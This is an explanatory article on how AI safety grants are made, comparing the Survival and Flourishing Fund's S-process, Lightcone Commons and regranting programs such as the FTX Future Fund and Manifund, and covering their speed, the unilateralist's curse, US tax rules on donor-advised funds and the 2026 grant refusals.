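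The Fund also ran three theme rounds in 2026, on climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement and empowerment. Each has its own specialist recommenders, who read only the applications for their theme, so these rounds are more separate than the tracks. Tallinn planned to give $2 million to $4 million through each round. The results were due by the end of November and had not appeared by the start of that month.

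### Stein-Perlman's criticism of the 2026 round

In his post about the Fund, Stein-Perlman thought it did far more good than harm, but guessed that its grants achieved only somewhat more than half of what a better system could achieve with the same money. The funders had not yet decided the 2026 grants, so he based this on past rounds and the design of the process. Another recommender from the 2026 round endorsed the whole post in a comment.

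His most serious complaint, given how the S-process works, is that some curves did not represent their authors' opinions. One experienced recommender had drawn every curve so that additional money became worthless once an applicant had $1.7 million. After Stein-Perlman objected, the recommender extended some of the curves. (The commenter who endorsed the post may have been this person, and thought the original figure made more sense in context.)

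A mistake like this can affect smaller grants too, because moving a curve's endpoint can change its slope along the whole curve. Suppose Ana had mistakenly drawn X's curve so that it reached 0 at $50,000 instead of $100,000. X would then receive about $29,200 instead of $47,500, even though both amounts are below the mistaken endpoint. Ana would have no obvious reason to notice, because $29,200 is a plausible grant.

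Matching pledges also caused confusion. Recommenders must value them separately from ordinary grants, but the organisers explained the details only at the end of the process. Stein-Perlman expected that several recommenders had left the settings at their defaults.

He also thought that recommenders paid too little attention to how long an applicant's money would last or whether another funder would have supported the applicant anyway. Good Ventures, the foundation that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna started, is often happy for other donors to skip the organisations it fully funds and support projects it won't. The Fund's software did not highlight this, and most recommenders were new to grantmaking and had little training.

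Stein-Perlman had written that every recommender evaluates every application except those they already know they don't want. Ethan Ashkie, who runs SFC, replied with several corrections, including that recommenders had to skim everything but could divide up the deeper work by claiming proposals. This correction is important, but claiming is a fairly weak way to divide labour, because it helps people avoid duplicating each other's work without making anyone responsible for a neglected applicant.

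Ashkie found one case in the software's edit log where Stein-Perlman's notes had reverted to an older version and three where the text had been cut short. He knew of one bug that stopped recommenders from finishing the skim. It affected three proposals, and SFC fixed it within a day of hearing about it. These faults sound less serious than the post implied, though Stein-Perlman listed many others, including some that nobody had reported.

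The two also disagreed about the application form. Stein-Perlman called it exceptionally long and believed he had not read any application in full. Recommenders often relied on AI summaries. Ashkie argued that a shorter form would attract more low-effort applications, which would compete with the good ones for attention. One commenter, who was used to applications of over 100 pages to the US National Institutes of Health, found the Fund's form much easier. Still, if recommenders mostly read summaries, applicants are writing a lot just to show that they are serious.

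Nobody disputed that the main round was slow. It runs once a year, and the announcement came more than five months after the deadline. Ashkie replied that Speculation Grants exist to get money out sooner, and that the people who make them had approved over $8 million in April and May. That is about an eighth of what the round later recommended, and such grants help small projects more than organisations that need a year's budget before they can hire. In September, Ashkie acknowledged that confusion over which recommendations SFC would carry out had also held up decisions.

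### Competing recommenders or a foundation's staff?

Even a better-run S-process round might have disadvantages compared with a foundation. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* (Stein-Perlman, 2026) compares the S-process with the more usual arrangement, where a donor sets the general direction and leaves the details to permanent staff. Stein-Perlman does not say which is better overall, and he attributes most of the Fund's problems to bad execution.

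A foundation can move quickly and make grants in private. It can also influence what an organisation does, for instance by offering money on condition that it drops a particular plan. Recommenders can say what they would like an organisation to do, but its leaders have little reason to listen to someone who may direct no money next year. A foundation can also assign one employee to follow each grantee and explain the funder's thinking to it.

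Stein-Perlman wrote that the Fund had no institutional knowledge and started over each year with new people. Someone apparently at SFC replied that this was an overstatement. Typically three to six of the six to twelve recommenders have served before, SFC's paid staff stay on, and 30 to 40 people make Speculation Grants from year to year. A good deal of knowledge therefore carries over, but someone who remembers an applicant from last year is not responsible for finding out what it did with its grant.

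Another commenter pointed out that a foundation can decide a project should exist, search for people to do it and promise to pay them, but a recommender who serves for three months and then returns to another job cannot make that promise. Better software would not solve this problem. A grantmaker working on reproductive genetics agreed and said each such grant takes at least days, and more often weeks or months. This effort is easily wasted when nobody has committed a budget. People with Speculation Grant budgets can do some of this work, but the same grantmaker thought the sums too small for biology, where a project may need several hundred thousand dollars. Each person's budget is now roughly $400,000 to $500,000, enough for only one or two projects of that size.

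Habryka argues mainly that the S-process lets the funder hear disagreement. Employees of a foundation share a reputation, so they have a reason to appear to agree and to protect each other from criticism. Evaluators with different worldviews have no such reason, and can tell the funder where a rival's recommendation is weak. Habryka thinks this helps to expose people who are good at winning grants but bad at using them. He also thinks that foundations waste a lot of effort on internal procedure, and that an S-process could become better than Coefficient Giving at preserving knowledge, though he admits this is "pretty unproven".

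Stein-Perlman was not convinced by the point about exposing such people. Recommenders also want to please the funder, and they may try harder than foundation staff because they know they are competing for money. They could learn which projects Tallinn likes and argue for those, in which case competition would produce several versions of his existing opinion.

The public argument over the 2026 round provides a little evidence for each of them. One commenter could not recall any other foundation grantmaker publicly explaining, as Stein-Perlman had just done, why their own foundation was doing a poor job. But the recommender who endorsed the post withheld their greatest concern, because the Fund had suggested waiting until it settled its policy in September.

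Habryka advises funders who don't already trust an evaluator to spend about ten hours reading evaluations and watching discussions. Those who bring their own evaluator could finish in two or three. A funder who spends only that long still shares costs with others, but probably learns little from the criticism that is supposed to make the method better than a foundation.

The bugs, the poor training, the confusion over matching pledges and most of the delay seem to have come from the way SFC ran the round. Unpredictable grant sizes come from the S-process itself, because funders keep control by leaving the budgets open until the end. The weakness in steering grantees and commissioning new projects also comes from the process, at least while recommenders serve for one round at a time. The difficulty of drawing accurate curves has both causes, because training would help but the task is inherently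 unfamiliar.

### What Lightcone Commons changed

Habryka set out to keep the core of the S-process and redesign the parts he disliked. Lightcone Commons asks evaluators for a "funding order" instead of numerical curves. An evaluator says which project should get money first, and at what point the next project becomes equally good. Ana would give X the first $40,000, and after that $3 to X for every $5 to Y. This produces the same grants as her curves without arbitrary units. Ana can still misjudge the point at which Y becomes as good as X, but she has to think about that point directly.

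Funders also write an order, which can include both projects and evaluators. When two funders want to support the same project, they split the amount they both want it to have in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one funder has three times the budget of another. The larger funder wants the project to have $100,000, and the smaller one wants it to have $150,000. They split the first $100,000 in the ratio 3 to 1, so the larger pays $75,000 and the smaller $25,000. The smaller funder then pays the remaining $50,000 alone, which brings its total to $75,000 as well.

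If the larger funder had hidden its interest in the project, the smaller one might have paid all $150,000. Lightcone Commons does not fully prevent this, and describes the rule as "good enough". Some features make it harder to hide an interest. By default, all participants can see funding orders, and if a funder changes a budget or an order near the end, the others can respond. The round closes only when every funder approves their own final grants. Funders then have two months to pay, and Lightcone bars anyone who doesn't from future rounds. No funder or evaluator can veto a grant that someone else wants to make.

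Tallinn used a simpler safeguard against being the only funder, offering the first round $10 million on condition that other funders put in another $10 million.

Most of the other changes reduce the amount of work that the process requires:

| | Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026 | Lightcone Commons |
|---|---|---|
| Entry to the round | A Speculation Grant or, rarely, whitelisting | No prior grant needed; evaluators can also recommend projects that never applied |
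| Reading | Skim about 200 proposals and form opinions on at least 50 | No minimum; a screening team reads and tags applications first |
| Meetings with other evaluators | Required | Optional |
| Matching pledges | Valued separately from grants | No special treatment |
| Specialised panels | Two tracks and three theme rounds | None, though funders can sponsor their own calls |
| Length of service | One round, with some people returning | Open-ended |
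| Time from deadline to decisions | Just over five months | Two months planned |

The application form has only four required sections, and applicants can edit their answers after submitting them. Sponsors can also call for applications. For example, the nonprofit Ought sponsors the Epistemics Fund, and applications to it also enter the standard round (Lightcone Commons, *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*).

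Open-ended service should help with institutional memory, because evaluators can follow an organisation from one round to the next and see colleagues' earlier comments on it. Direct grantors can look for new projects between rounds. But applicants will probably find their grants just as hard to predict as before, since the amount each evaluator directs can change until the funders lock in their decisions. Dropping the minimum reading requirement lets evaluators stick to subjects they understand, but an unusual application may not get a serious reading if it falls outside everyone's specialty.

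The first round attracted about $45 million, by a later estimate, well above the $15 million to $25 million Habryka had predicted at the launch. Applications closed on August 23. On November 1 Manifold Markets, a company that runs a prediction market, announced that the funders had collectively decided to grant it $275,000. The announcement came ten weeks after the deadline, about a week later than planned but in less than half the time the Survival and Flourishing Fund had taken. By mid-November Lightcone Commons had published a report on the round.

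Stein-Perlman had hoped that the new system would be much better than the Fund's, and he has since become an evaluator for the new system. The second round is due to close in mid-December. Lightcone now aims to hold a round every month, and Habryka hopes to reach that pace in early 2027 and cut the average wait for a decision to two or three weeks. Applicants would welcome this, but evaluators would have much less time to criticise each other's recommendations on a new project, and Habryka's case against foundations depends largely on that criticism.

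## How does a regranting program work?

In a regranting program, a donor provides the money and the program divides it into personal budgets for regrantors. The program's staff check each grant for legal problems and obvious dangers, then pay the recipient. They don't normally ask whether the grant is the best use of the money, because the donor has delegated that judgment to the regrantor. This avoids most of the discussion that a committee or an S-process round requires.

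A regrantor directs a budget, but the program holds the money. The program can refuse a grant, add to a successful regrantor's budget or let an unused budget expire.

### The FTX Future Fund's program

In February 2022 the FTX Future Fund invited 21 people to try regranting. As it explained in *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022), it expected them to come up with grants, deal with the grantees and ensure the quality of their own work, while the Fund would do only the final review and payment. It kept the regrantors' names private.

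By April there were more than 100 regrantors, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. The Fund set aside over $100 million for a six-month trial. More than 50 other people had no budgets but could recommend grants on a short form. The Fund placed people in these groups partly at random. Comparing the groups might have shown how much difference a personal budget makes, but FTX collapsed soon after the trial was due to end.

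The Fund's staff checked each proposed grant mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually approved it within 72 hours. In one case described in the Future Fund's June 2022 update, a regrantor came across a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by a law student, Braden Leach, and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity. The Fund approved the $175,000 grant within 24 hours, in time for Leach to choose it over a law firm's offer.

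Regrantors earned more if they made more and better grants. Part of their pay depended on whether the Fund itself later supported projects they had been the first to back.

By mid-June the regrantors had made 168 grants worth about $31 million. (Manifund's figure of about $100 million for the whole program may describe the budget more than the grants, since roughly that much was set aside.) Eleven grants of at least $500,000 made up $23 million of the total, including $5 million to Ought for Elicit, an AI research assistant. The 110 grants under $50,000 totaled only $2 million. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants, while a few had spent their whole budgets and received more money.

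The Fund's staff thought they would not have known about most of these projects without the regrantors. But they estimated that about 80% of the money went to grants they would probably have made without giving the regrantor's opinion much extra weight. Regrantors therefore seem to have helped more by finding projects than by approving grants the staff would have refused. The other 20%, or roughly $6 million, may have depended on individual regrantors' freedom to decide.

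### Manifund's program since 2023

Manifund adopted the model with much less money and made the regrantors' names and grants public. An anonymous donor gave $1.5 million of the first round's funding. Donors can support the whole program, add to particular regrantors' budgets or nominate regrantors of their own. Manifund asks large donors for an extra 5% to cover its costs.

Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, a public dashboard, listed $5.1 million in 331 grants by mid-2026.

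| Cycle | Money available | Regrantors | Starting budgets | Grants made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | About $2 million at the 2023 launch | 14 at the launch | $50,000 to $400,000 | 185, worth about $3.1 million |
| 2025 (April 2025 to June 2026) | About $2.1 million | 13 | $100,000 or more | 146, worth $2.0 million |
| 2026, as planned | At least $2 million, ideally $5 million | 10 to 15, or 35 with the larger sum | $100,000, or $50,000 to $200,000 with the larger sum | |

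The average grant in the 2025 cycle was about $14,000, and some regrantors were much more active than others. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave about $450,000 and Joel Becker, then at the AI evaluation group METR, gave about $350,000. Together they directed about 40% of the money. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, made the most grants, 38, for a total of about $215,000. Three of the ten regrantors Manifund (2025) announced at the start of the cycle do not appear in the list of grants. They may have left before receiving a budget, but the pattern resembles the Future Fund's.

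Manifund advises regrantors to make grants that are "local, small & fast". It reasons that an organisation that has already raised $1 million should be visible to larger funders. Yet two organisations received a quarter of the 2025 cycle's money. The research group Forethought got $365,000, and Lightcone Infrastructure, which had received $2 million from the Future Fund in 2022, got $135,000. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research gave Lightcone about half of what remained in his budget, though he noted that it was not the kind of thing he had meant to fund. Perhaps regrantors ran short of good small projects or thought Lightcone was better. Several also wrote that Lightcone had trouble getting money from the usual funders.

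### How Timaeus got its first grant

In 2023, Timaeus, a new AI safety research group, posted a funding proposal on Manifund. Evan Hubinger, a regrantor who had also served on the Long-Term Future Fund's committee, pledged money and explained why in a public comment. Rachel Weinberg, who worked at Manifund, and Ryan Kidd then added money from their own budgets because of Hubinger's endorsement, according to Manifund. Marcus Abramovitch, another regrantor, also contributed, and Timaeus received $143,000 that August.

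The rest of the procedure is the same for every grant. Once Manifund's staff approve it, the money moves into the recipient's Manifund account, and the recipient withdraws it. Manifund's original target was under two weeks, and by 2025 it could get money into a grantee's bank account in under a week when necessary. These are a target and a best case, so the average could be longer.

Manifund believes the regrantors' comments later helped Timaeus raise money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The comments were probably useful evidence, but a funder should not count them as independent assessments, because at least two of the regrantors had relied partly on the first.

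Regrantors can also invite applications. Nanda asked Forethought to apply and gave it $200,000 in February 2026. Four other regrantors added $165,000 the same month.

### Regrantors who bring their own money

For 2026, Manifund invited people with at least $50,000 to give away, particularly employees of AI companies, to become self-funded regrantors. Manifund wrote that many of its best past regrantors had worked at such companies and had good judgment, but had little cash until their shares became easier to sell. It planned to ask them to pay for part of their own budgets.

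People who already have the money may still need a program, partly because many promising recipients are individuals or companies, and most donor-advised funds (charitable accounts from which a donor recommends gifts) will pay only established charities. Manifund acts as the fiscal sponsor, arranges the grant agreement and sends the payment. It also handles investments and loans. Jueyan Zhang of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has used it to invest $400,000 in the company Equistamp and to lend the same amount to the research lab Ink & Switch. If an investment pays off or a borrower repays, the money normally returns to the regrantor's account for further grants.

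The pilot was a microgrants program run by Leo Gao, an AI researcher who asked Manifund for help with the logistics and launched the program the same day. According to Manifund's *Find funding, fast*, Gao offers grants of $10,000, mainly for alignment work, and accepts applications continuously. Gao wanted to support ideas that other funders might hesitate to fund, and had made ten grants by the summer of 2026.

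Self-funded regranting lacks the delegation that defines ordinary regranting, because the donor also chooses the grants. Nobody else can cut the budget after a run of poor choices, so Manifund's approval is the only outside check. Self-funding also does little to spread financial risk. Austin Chen of Manifund suspects that the fortunes of Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz depend heavily on AI companies too. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Chen asks what would happen to the field's funding if those companies lost 80% of their value.

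### The grantmaking.ai round

The $1 million grantmaking.ai round of 2026 combined regrantors with an open call. Matt Brooks, Anton Makiievskyi and Melissa Samworth organised it and recruited three Manifund regrantors, Kidd, Abramovitch and Gavin Leech, to review applications for grants of $5,000 to $50,000. The organisers set aside $100,000 of this as regranting budgets for the people who wrote the best comments on other applicants' proposals.

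The round made 33 grants, accepting just under 6% of applications. The Future Fund's open call had accepted 4% of more than 1,700 applications. Its staff found that the open call took over twice as much of their time per dollar as regranting did, not counting the regrantors' own hours. An open call reaches people whom no regrantor knows, but someone has to read and reject most of the applications.

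Even here, one reviewer's support was apparently enough for many grants. Most of the notes on Manifund's page for grantmaking.ai's account cite a recommendation by Leech alone. In the seven cases where the page showed both dates, the transfer was made within about four days of the recommendation. At the time, 18 projects had received $557,800 and another eight had pending offers worth $239,650, including one that was at least eight days old.

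*We're building grantmaking.ai* proposes to continue at about $1 million a month if the first round goes well. The organisers would also help other funders run rounds with their own preferences and reviewers.

### Speculation grants and direct grantors

The people who make Speculation Grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund have budgets of $400,000 to $500,000 each, much larger than those of most Manifund regrantors. They approved $8 million in April and May 2026, or about $200,000 per person.

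Because a timely Speculation Grant guarantees a place in the main round, any one of these roughly 40 people can admit an applicant, even if the others dislike the project. An applicant whom none of them knows or finds interesting has very little chance. The recommenders review admitted projects before they receive a larger sum, which limits how much one person's mistake can cost.

At Lightcone Commons, the next round determines whether direct grantors get back the money they granted. If the round allocates $50,000 to a project that already has a $10,000 direct grant, the first $10,000 refills the grantor's budget and the project should get the remaining $40,000. If the round allocates nothing to the project, the project keeps its $10,000 and the grantor's budget stays $10,000 lower.

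This rewards people for being early to back projects that the round's funders and evaluators judge to be good. Someone who keeps backing poor projects will run out of money, but so will someone who keeps backing excellent projects that nobody else appreciates, and a funder might especially want that person to have a budget. The Future Fund's pay scheme had a similar drawback, since it rewarded regrantors for guessing what the Fund would like.

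### How much do speed and independence help?

Regranting is faster than the Long-Term Future Fund's committee or the S-process, partly because its grants are small. Manifund also recommends BlueDot Impact's rapid grants for their speed, so a program can be quick without giving personal budgets to outside experts. Speed matters most to applicants who have another offer, like Leach, and to researchers who need travel money before a conference. An organisation planning next year's budget gains less from it.

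The evidence that regrantors take initiative is more mixed. The Future Fund's regrantors found many unfamiliar projects, and Nanda gave $60,000 to a blogging fellowship run by the magazine *Asterisk* that he thought had "fallen through the cracks" of the existing system. But a personal budget doesn't make a busy person look for projects. Two months after the Future Fund expanded its program, over half of its regrantors had given nothing, and Manifund's first regrantors also started slowly. A program probably has to invite many more people than it needs, or quickly move money to the regrantors who use it.

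Freedom from a committee's veto is the hardest advantage to measure. If the only committee member who knows the subject is also the only one enthusiastic about a project, averaging the scores loses the best information. The Future Fund's 80% estimate suggests that this problem affected a minority of the money, though the affected grants might have been the ones with the most to gain.

### The unilateralist's curse

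Letting many people each fund projects alone also creates a risk. If a project is harmful, most of them may see this and decline, but it goes ahead if just one funds it. The decision therefore rests with the most optimistic person, who is often the most mistaken. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse.

The risk can grow quickly with the number of regrantors. Suppose a project's true value is −1, where anything below 0 does more harm than good, and each regrantor's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. One regrantor will wrongly judge the project good about 16% of the time. If 13 regrantors judge it independently, as many as Manifund had in 2025, the chance that at least one will want to fund it is 1 − 0.841¹³, or about 89%. A committee that averages three such estimates would approve it about 4% of the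 time.

The committee also approves a good project (true value +1) about 96% of the time, so the 13 regrantors can add very little. The argument for regranting therefore depends on some people knowing much more than others about a particular project, which the calculation leaves out.

A commenter on the Future Fund's update argued against publishing the regrantors' names because an applicant could then approach one regrantor after another until somebody agreed. Manifund accepts more of this risk, since every regrantor can see every public proposal. But secrecy also had drawbacks, and may not have worked very well. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Nathan Young (2026) passes on unconfirmed second-hand reports that groups of friends performed for Future Fund regrantors, and that one regrantor favoured people they found attractive. Chen replied that he respected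 the reasons for secrecy but thought it might have failed to prevent such distortions.

The main safeguard is the program's own review. Staff can veto a grant that looks dangerous even if they leave questions of quality to the regrantor. The Future Fund rejected some proposals that seemed harmful or inappropriate. It found fewer of these than it expected, and acknowledged that it may also have rejected worthwhile projects out of caution. Manifund's stated checks, on legality and mission, are narrower.

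Limited budgets also help, because a regrantor has to prefer a project to every other use of the money, not just think it slightly better than nothing. In the example, if each regrantor funded only projects they rated above +1, the chance that at least one of the 13 would choose the harmful project would fall from 89% to about 26%. The remaining risk is still far from negligible, and limited budgets help less when regrantors have more money than good ideas.

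For most grants the worst likely result is wasted money, but the effects of a project in politics or biosecurity may have little to do with its cost. In October 2025, for example, Kidd gave $10,000 through Manifund to a persuasion campaign for an AI treaty between the United States and China. Such a campaign could do a lot of good or could irritate the officials whose support it needs, so a second opinion would be more useful there than on a request for computing time.

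Chen says more broadly that the major errors around the Future Fund's regranting were "errors of omission not commission". The large number of inactive regrantors fits this view. But Chen runs a regranting program, and both kinds of error are hard to count, because a harmful grant may not look harmful for years and nobody keeps a list of good projects that never found a supporter.

### Duplicated checks

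In March 2026 four Manifund regrantors each gave $10,000 to Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. If all four investigated it separately, they did the same work four times for a fairly small grant. If three of them trusted the first, they saved time, but their grants added little evidence that Transluce was worth funding. Public comments help regrantors share the work, but also make it easier for them to repeat one another's mistakes. The organisers of the grantmaking.ai round considered preventing this by hiding reviewers' scores from one another, but decided not to for the first round.

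One commenter on Manifund's 2023 launch, who had worked with the Long-Term Future Fund, suggested hiring a full-time investigator to gather information about applicants for all the regrantors. The investigator could also follow up on grants and keep a list of expert advisers. Manifund's Chen was open to the idea but wondered what regrantors would then do besides scout for opportunities. Chen also thought that for grants below about $20,000, moving quickly was usually better than coordinating.

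That seems right for a small grant with little potential for harm, where an extra day of checking can take more time than it's worth. The Future Fund's experience also suggests that scouting was the most valuable thing its regrantors did. A shared investigator would let regrantors keep scouting, and might reduce adverse selection by asking other funders about applicants.

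## Who is legally responsible for the grants they recommend?

Regrantors, fund managers and recommenders only advise on grants, even when they are rarely overruled. Whoever pays the grant is legally responsible for it, which may be a charity, a company or the donor.

### Why charities call it a recommendation

Americans can deduct gifts to charities from their taxable income, but not gifts to individuals. A donor who wanted to support a friend's research might therefore try to get the deduction by sending the money through a charity. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, addressed a similar problem in Revenue Ruling 63-252, which covers American charities that collect money for organisations abroad. If the charity must pass on whatever it collects, it is only a conduit and its donors get no deduction. Donors do get the deduction if the charity has reviewed the foreign project,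 approved it as serving the charity's own purposes, and kept control and discretion over the money.

Revenue Ruling 68-489 applies much the same test to whether a charity keeps its own tax exemption. A charity may fund organisations that are not charities if it limits the grants to specific projects that further its purposes, retains control and discretion over the money, and has records showing that the recipients spent it properly. Under Revenue Ruling 56-304, charities that pay individuals should record how they chose each recipient and whether the recipient is related to the charity's officers or major donors.

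A charity can therefore take nearly all its advice from a regrantor, but it can't promise to always follow that advice. Manifund reserves the right to veto a grant for any reason, though it expects to defer to its regrantors often. The rulings set no minimum length for a review, so a check of a day or two can be enough. A charity that approved every recommendation without reading it would have more trouble showing that it was in control.

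### Stricter rules for donor-advised funds and foundations

Much of the money in this field passes through donor-advised funds. The donor gives money to a charity called a sponsoring organisation, which owns it from then on. The donor takes the tax deduction immediately and later advises the sponsor on where to send the money.

Section 4966 of the Internal Revenue Code makes it expensive for a sponsor to pay an individual from such a fund. The sponsor owes a tax of 20% of the payment, and a manager who knowingly agreed to it owes 5%, up to $10,000. On a $30,000 grant that comes to $6,000 for the sponsor and $1,500 for the manager. The sponsor can pay a company, but only for a charitable purpose and only if it takes "expenditure responsibility", which means collecting reports and making sure the company spends the money as agreed. (Confusingly, the statute calls the people who can owe the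 5% "fund managers". It means the sponsor's officers, directors, trustees and responsible employees, not a committee like the Long-Term Future Fund's.)

Section 4967 deals with donors and advisers who profit from their own advice. If a donor recommends a grant that leads to a $30,000 benefit for the donor's brother, the tax is 125% of the benefit, or $37,500.

It isn't always clear whether a regrantor's budget is a donor-advised fund. The statute covers an account identified with particular donors' contributions if a donor, or someone the donor appointed, advises on the grants because of the donation. A regrantor whom Manifund selects to spend other people's money probably falls outside this definition. Regrantors nominated by a large donor are more likely to fall within it, and those who bring their own money are more likely still. The classification would depend largely on the agreement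 between Manifund and the donor, and on who actually appointed the regrantor. If a budget did count as a donor-advised fund, paying individuals from it would trigger the tax.

In November 2023 the US Treasury proposed regulations that would define more precisely who counts as a donor's adviser. It held hearings in May 2024, but the rules were still proposals in mid-2025. As drafted, they would apply only to tax years ending on or after the day the Treasury publishes a final version, so until then charities have to work from the statute.

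Section 4945 places separate restrictions on private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company. Before a foundation gives individuals money for travel, study or similar purposes, the IRS must approve its procedure for choosing them. Grants to most organisations that aren't public charities require expenditure responsibility, and the foundation owes tax on money it earmarks for lobbying. The penalties start at the same 20% and 5%. A public charity such as Manifund doesn't need advance IRS approval, which is one reason a rich donor might use it for small grants to individuals.

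### One $30,000 grant through four organisations

Suppose an independent researcher with no employer or affiliated charity wants $30,000 for six months of work on detecting deception by AI systems. The researcher could get the money through any of these routes, although the last closed in August 2026.

| Organisation | Legal arrangement | How the researcher gets paid | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
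| Manifund | A US charity that also acts as fiscal sponsor | Manifund reviews a regrantor's recommendation and pays the researcher | Manifund |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | A "virtual fund" that organises other people's donations | The funder's money goes to a fiscal sponsor, which pays the researcher | Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the funder, the charity holding any donor-advised fund, and the fiscal sponsor |
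| Lightcone Commons | A platform with a charity and a company for making payments | The charity sponsors the researcher if the work is charitable; otherwise only funders who can make non-charitable grants can help | The funder, and Lightcone if the funder uses its payment services |
| Long-Term Future Fund | A fund inside the Centre for Effective Altruism | The Centre checks the committee's recommendation and pays the researcher | The Centre |

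Manifund is the simplest of these for the researcher because it can pay individuals directly. It generally does not allow donations to political campaigns or lobbying. The 5% it asks large donors to add would come to $1,500 on this grant.

Grants made through the Survival and Flourishing Fund involve more institutions because the Fund mainly helps donors decide where to give. It has a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a sponsoring organisation, and occasionally uses others. SFC, the company that runs the rounds, pays some grants itself. Applicants without a charity must have an agreement with a fiscal sponsor before they apply, probably partly because a donor-advised fund can't easily pay an individual.

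In a very similar case in 2026, the Fund recommended $26,000 for research led by Petr Salaba, with a Czech association called Epistea as the receiving charity. A sponsor in this position is responsible for making sure the project serves the sponsor's own charitable purposes. It may also charge for this work. If it kept 5% of a $30,000 grant, the researcher would get $28,500.

On Lightcone Commons, the researcher would get the full $30,000 and the funder would normally pay $31,500, including fees. The funder could also send the money directly from a bank account or a donor-advised fund, subject to the rules above, for the same fees. Lightcone may refuse to send a particular grant through its own charity or company, but the funder could then look for another way to pay.

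The Long-Term Future Fund's committee had no such alternative, because the host held all its money. *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) describes the committee's choices as "only a set of grant recommendations" to the Centre, which would check that they fitted its charitable objectives and were practical to pay. A host like this can affect grants without refusing any, because managers may avoid proposing grants that would be awkward for it, as Parikh did.

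### The grants that SFC refused in 2026

A charity must be able to refuse a grant because it has legal control over the money. SFC had broader grounds for its refusals in 2026. It is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and it says it takes responsibility for the effects of the grants it helps to make. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) describes declining a grant as part of SFC's "basic autonomy", and as most likely when SFC thinks the risks outweigh the benefits.

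SFC invited outside organisations it trusted to review 30 to 35 difficult proposals, perhaps a sixth of the round's total, and mark each one positive, negative or abstain. SFC initially gave recommenders and the people who make Speculation Grants the impression that this panel voted on grants and could veto them. It later said that the panel only gave advice, and that confusion inside SFC about the panel's role had caused the mistake. Ethan Ashkie, SFC's chief executive, took responsibility for the mistake.

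SFC kept the power to refuse after the correction. In a September update, which Manifund quotes, Ashkie acknowledged that the process had caused "backlash from some Evaluators" and delays, and that SFC had not facilitated some grants that evaluators had recommended. SFC explained that it doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend money for work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public debate about AI.

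Zach Stein-Perlman, one of the recommenders, had already complained about part of this. *SFF is very suboptimal* describes confusing new eligibility policies, some of them meant to avoid funding a large share of "advocacy" projects. He thought the policies wasted evaluators' time, left people uncertain and risked excluding good projects. This is partly an objection to the timing, since a recommender who learns the rules only after reading 200 proposals has already spent time on the ineligible ones.

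The final list suggests that SFC didn't refuse advocacy altogether. PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a halt to developing the most powerful AI systems, was recommended for about $1.5 million, and its German counterpart for $38,000. Some policy groups that did well in 2025, such as the AI Policy Institute and Encode, are missing from the 2026 list. That isn't evidence that SFC refused them, because they may not have applied or the recommenders may have preferred other projects.

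The panel raises a separate problem, because organisations that compete for the same donors have an interest in each other's grants, even when they try to be fair. SFC chose the panel's members from organisations it had previously worked with or recommended for funding. Four of the nine agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. All of these except the Center for Human-Compatible AI also appear in the 2026 list of recommendations, for about $2.4 million in total, including matching pledges. Panel members had no veto, and there is no sign that any of them commented on its own application.

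SFC typically tells recommenders how many panel members were for and against a grant, but only its own staff and the funders see what each organisation said. This lets members speak freely about their peers. But it also prevents a recommender from asking a favourite project's critics to defend their objections, which is the kind of argument the S-process is supposed to encourage.

If SFC refuses a grant, either of the round's two funders, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, can still support the project in some other way. SFC expects to refuse more grants and consult the panel more often if AI makes the world more chaotic.

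### The withdrawal of John Wentworth's grant

SFC's refusals came before the Fund published its results, but the Fund cancelled its recommendation for John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, after announcing it. On October 3, three days after the announcement, the Fund said it had learned of public statements by Wentworth that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Wentworth kept a Speculation Grant that the Fund had already paid, but the funders would not pay the rest of the money.

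The explanation, as Manifund reports it, doesn't identify the statements and includes no criticism of Wentworth's research. Manifund gives only the Fund's side, which isn't enough to judge whether the decision was fair. The recommenders' opinion of the research was probably not the reason for the decision, since in 2025 the Main Track, the Freedom Track and the averaged "synthetic" recommender had all contributed to a recommendation of $258,000 for Wentworth's work.

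A published recommendation does not guarantee a grant. When the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced its 2025 results, $18.42 million of the $34.33 million total was still unpaid, not counting matching pledges. The fund warned that some recommendations might never become grants if they proved too difficult or time-consuming for Tallinn to complete. A sensible applicant would wait for the money, or at least a signed agreement, before hiring anyone.

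Speculation Grants reduce this risk because they arrive early. Wentworth had a $200,000 Speculation Grant toward the 2025 recommendation, so a withdrawal at the same stage that year would probably have cost him about $58,000. An applicant with a $20,000 Speculation Grant and a much larger recommendation could lose far more.

### What happened when the Future Fund collapsed

The FTX Future Fund's regrantors lost their source of funding when FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. The Fund's staff resigned around the same time, saying that they could no longer process grants and that many commitments would probably go unpaid. Regrantors had never held the money themselves, so they had no grant money to give the people whose projects they had recommended. Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply for replacement funding.

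People who had received their grants risked having to give them back. US bankruptcy law allows a bankrupt company's estate to recover some payments made in the two years before the filing. This can include money that an insolvent company gave away without getting similar value in return, even if the recipient was honest. The Future Fund opened in February 2022, so all its grants fell within the two years.

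The estate argued that the money should go to FTX's customers, who had lost their savings. Grantees could reply that they had accepted it in good faith and had often spent it on salaries, as intended. Both arguments are reasonable, but the estate's is stronger in law. In late 2023 Effective Ventures, the charity that then hosted the Long-Term Future Fund, agreed to pay the estate about $26.8 million, as much as it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

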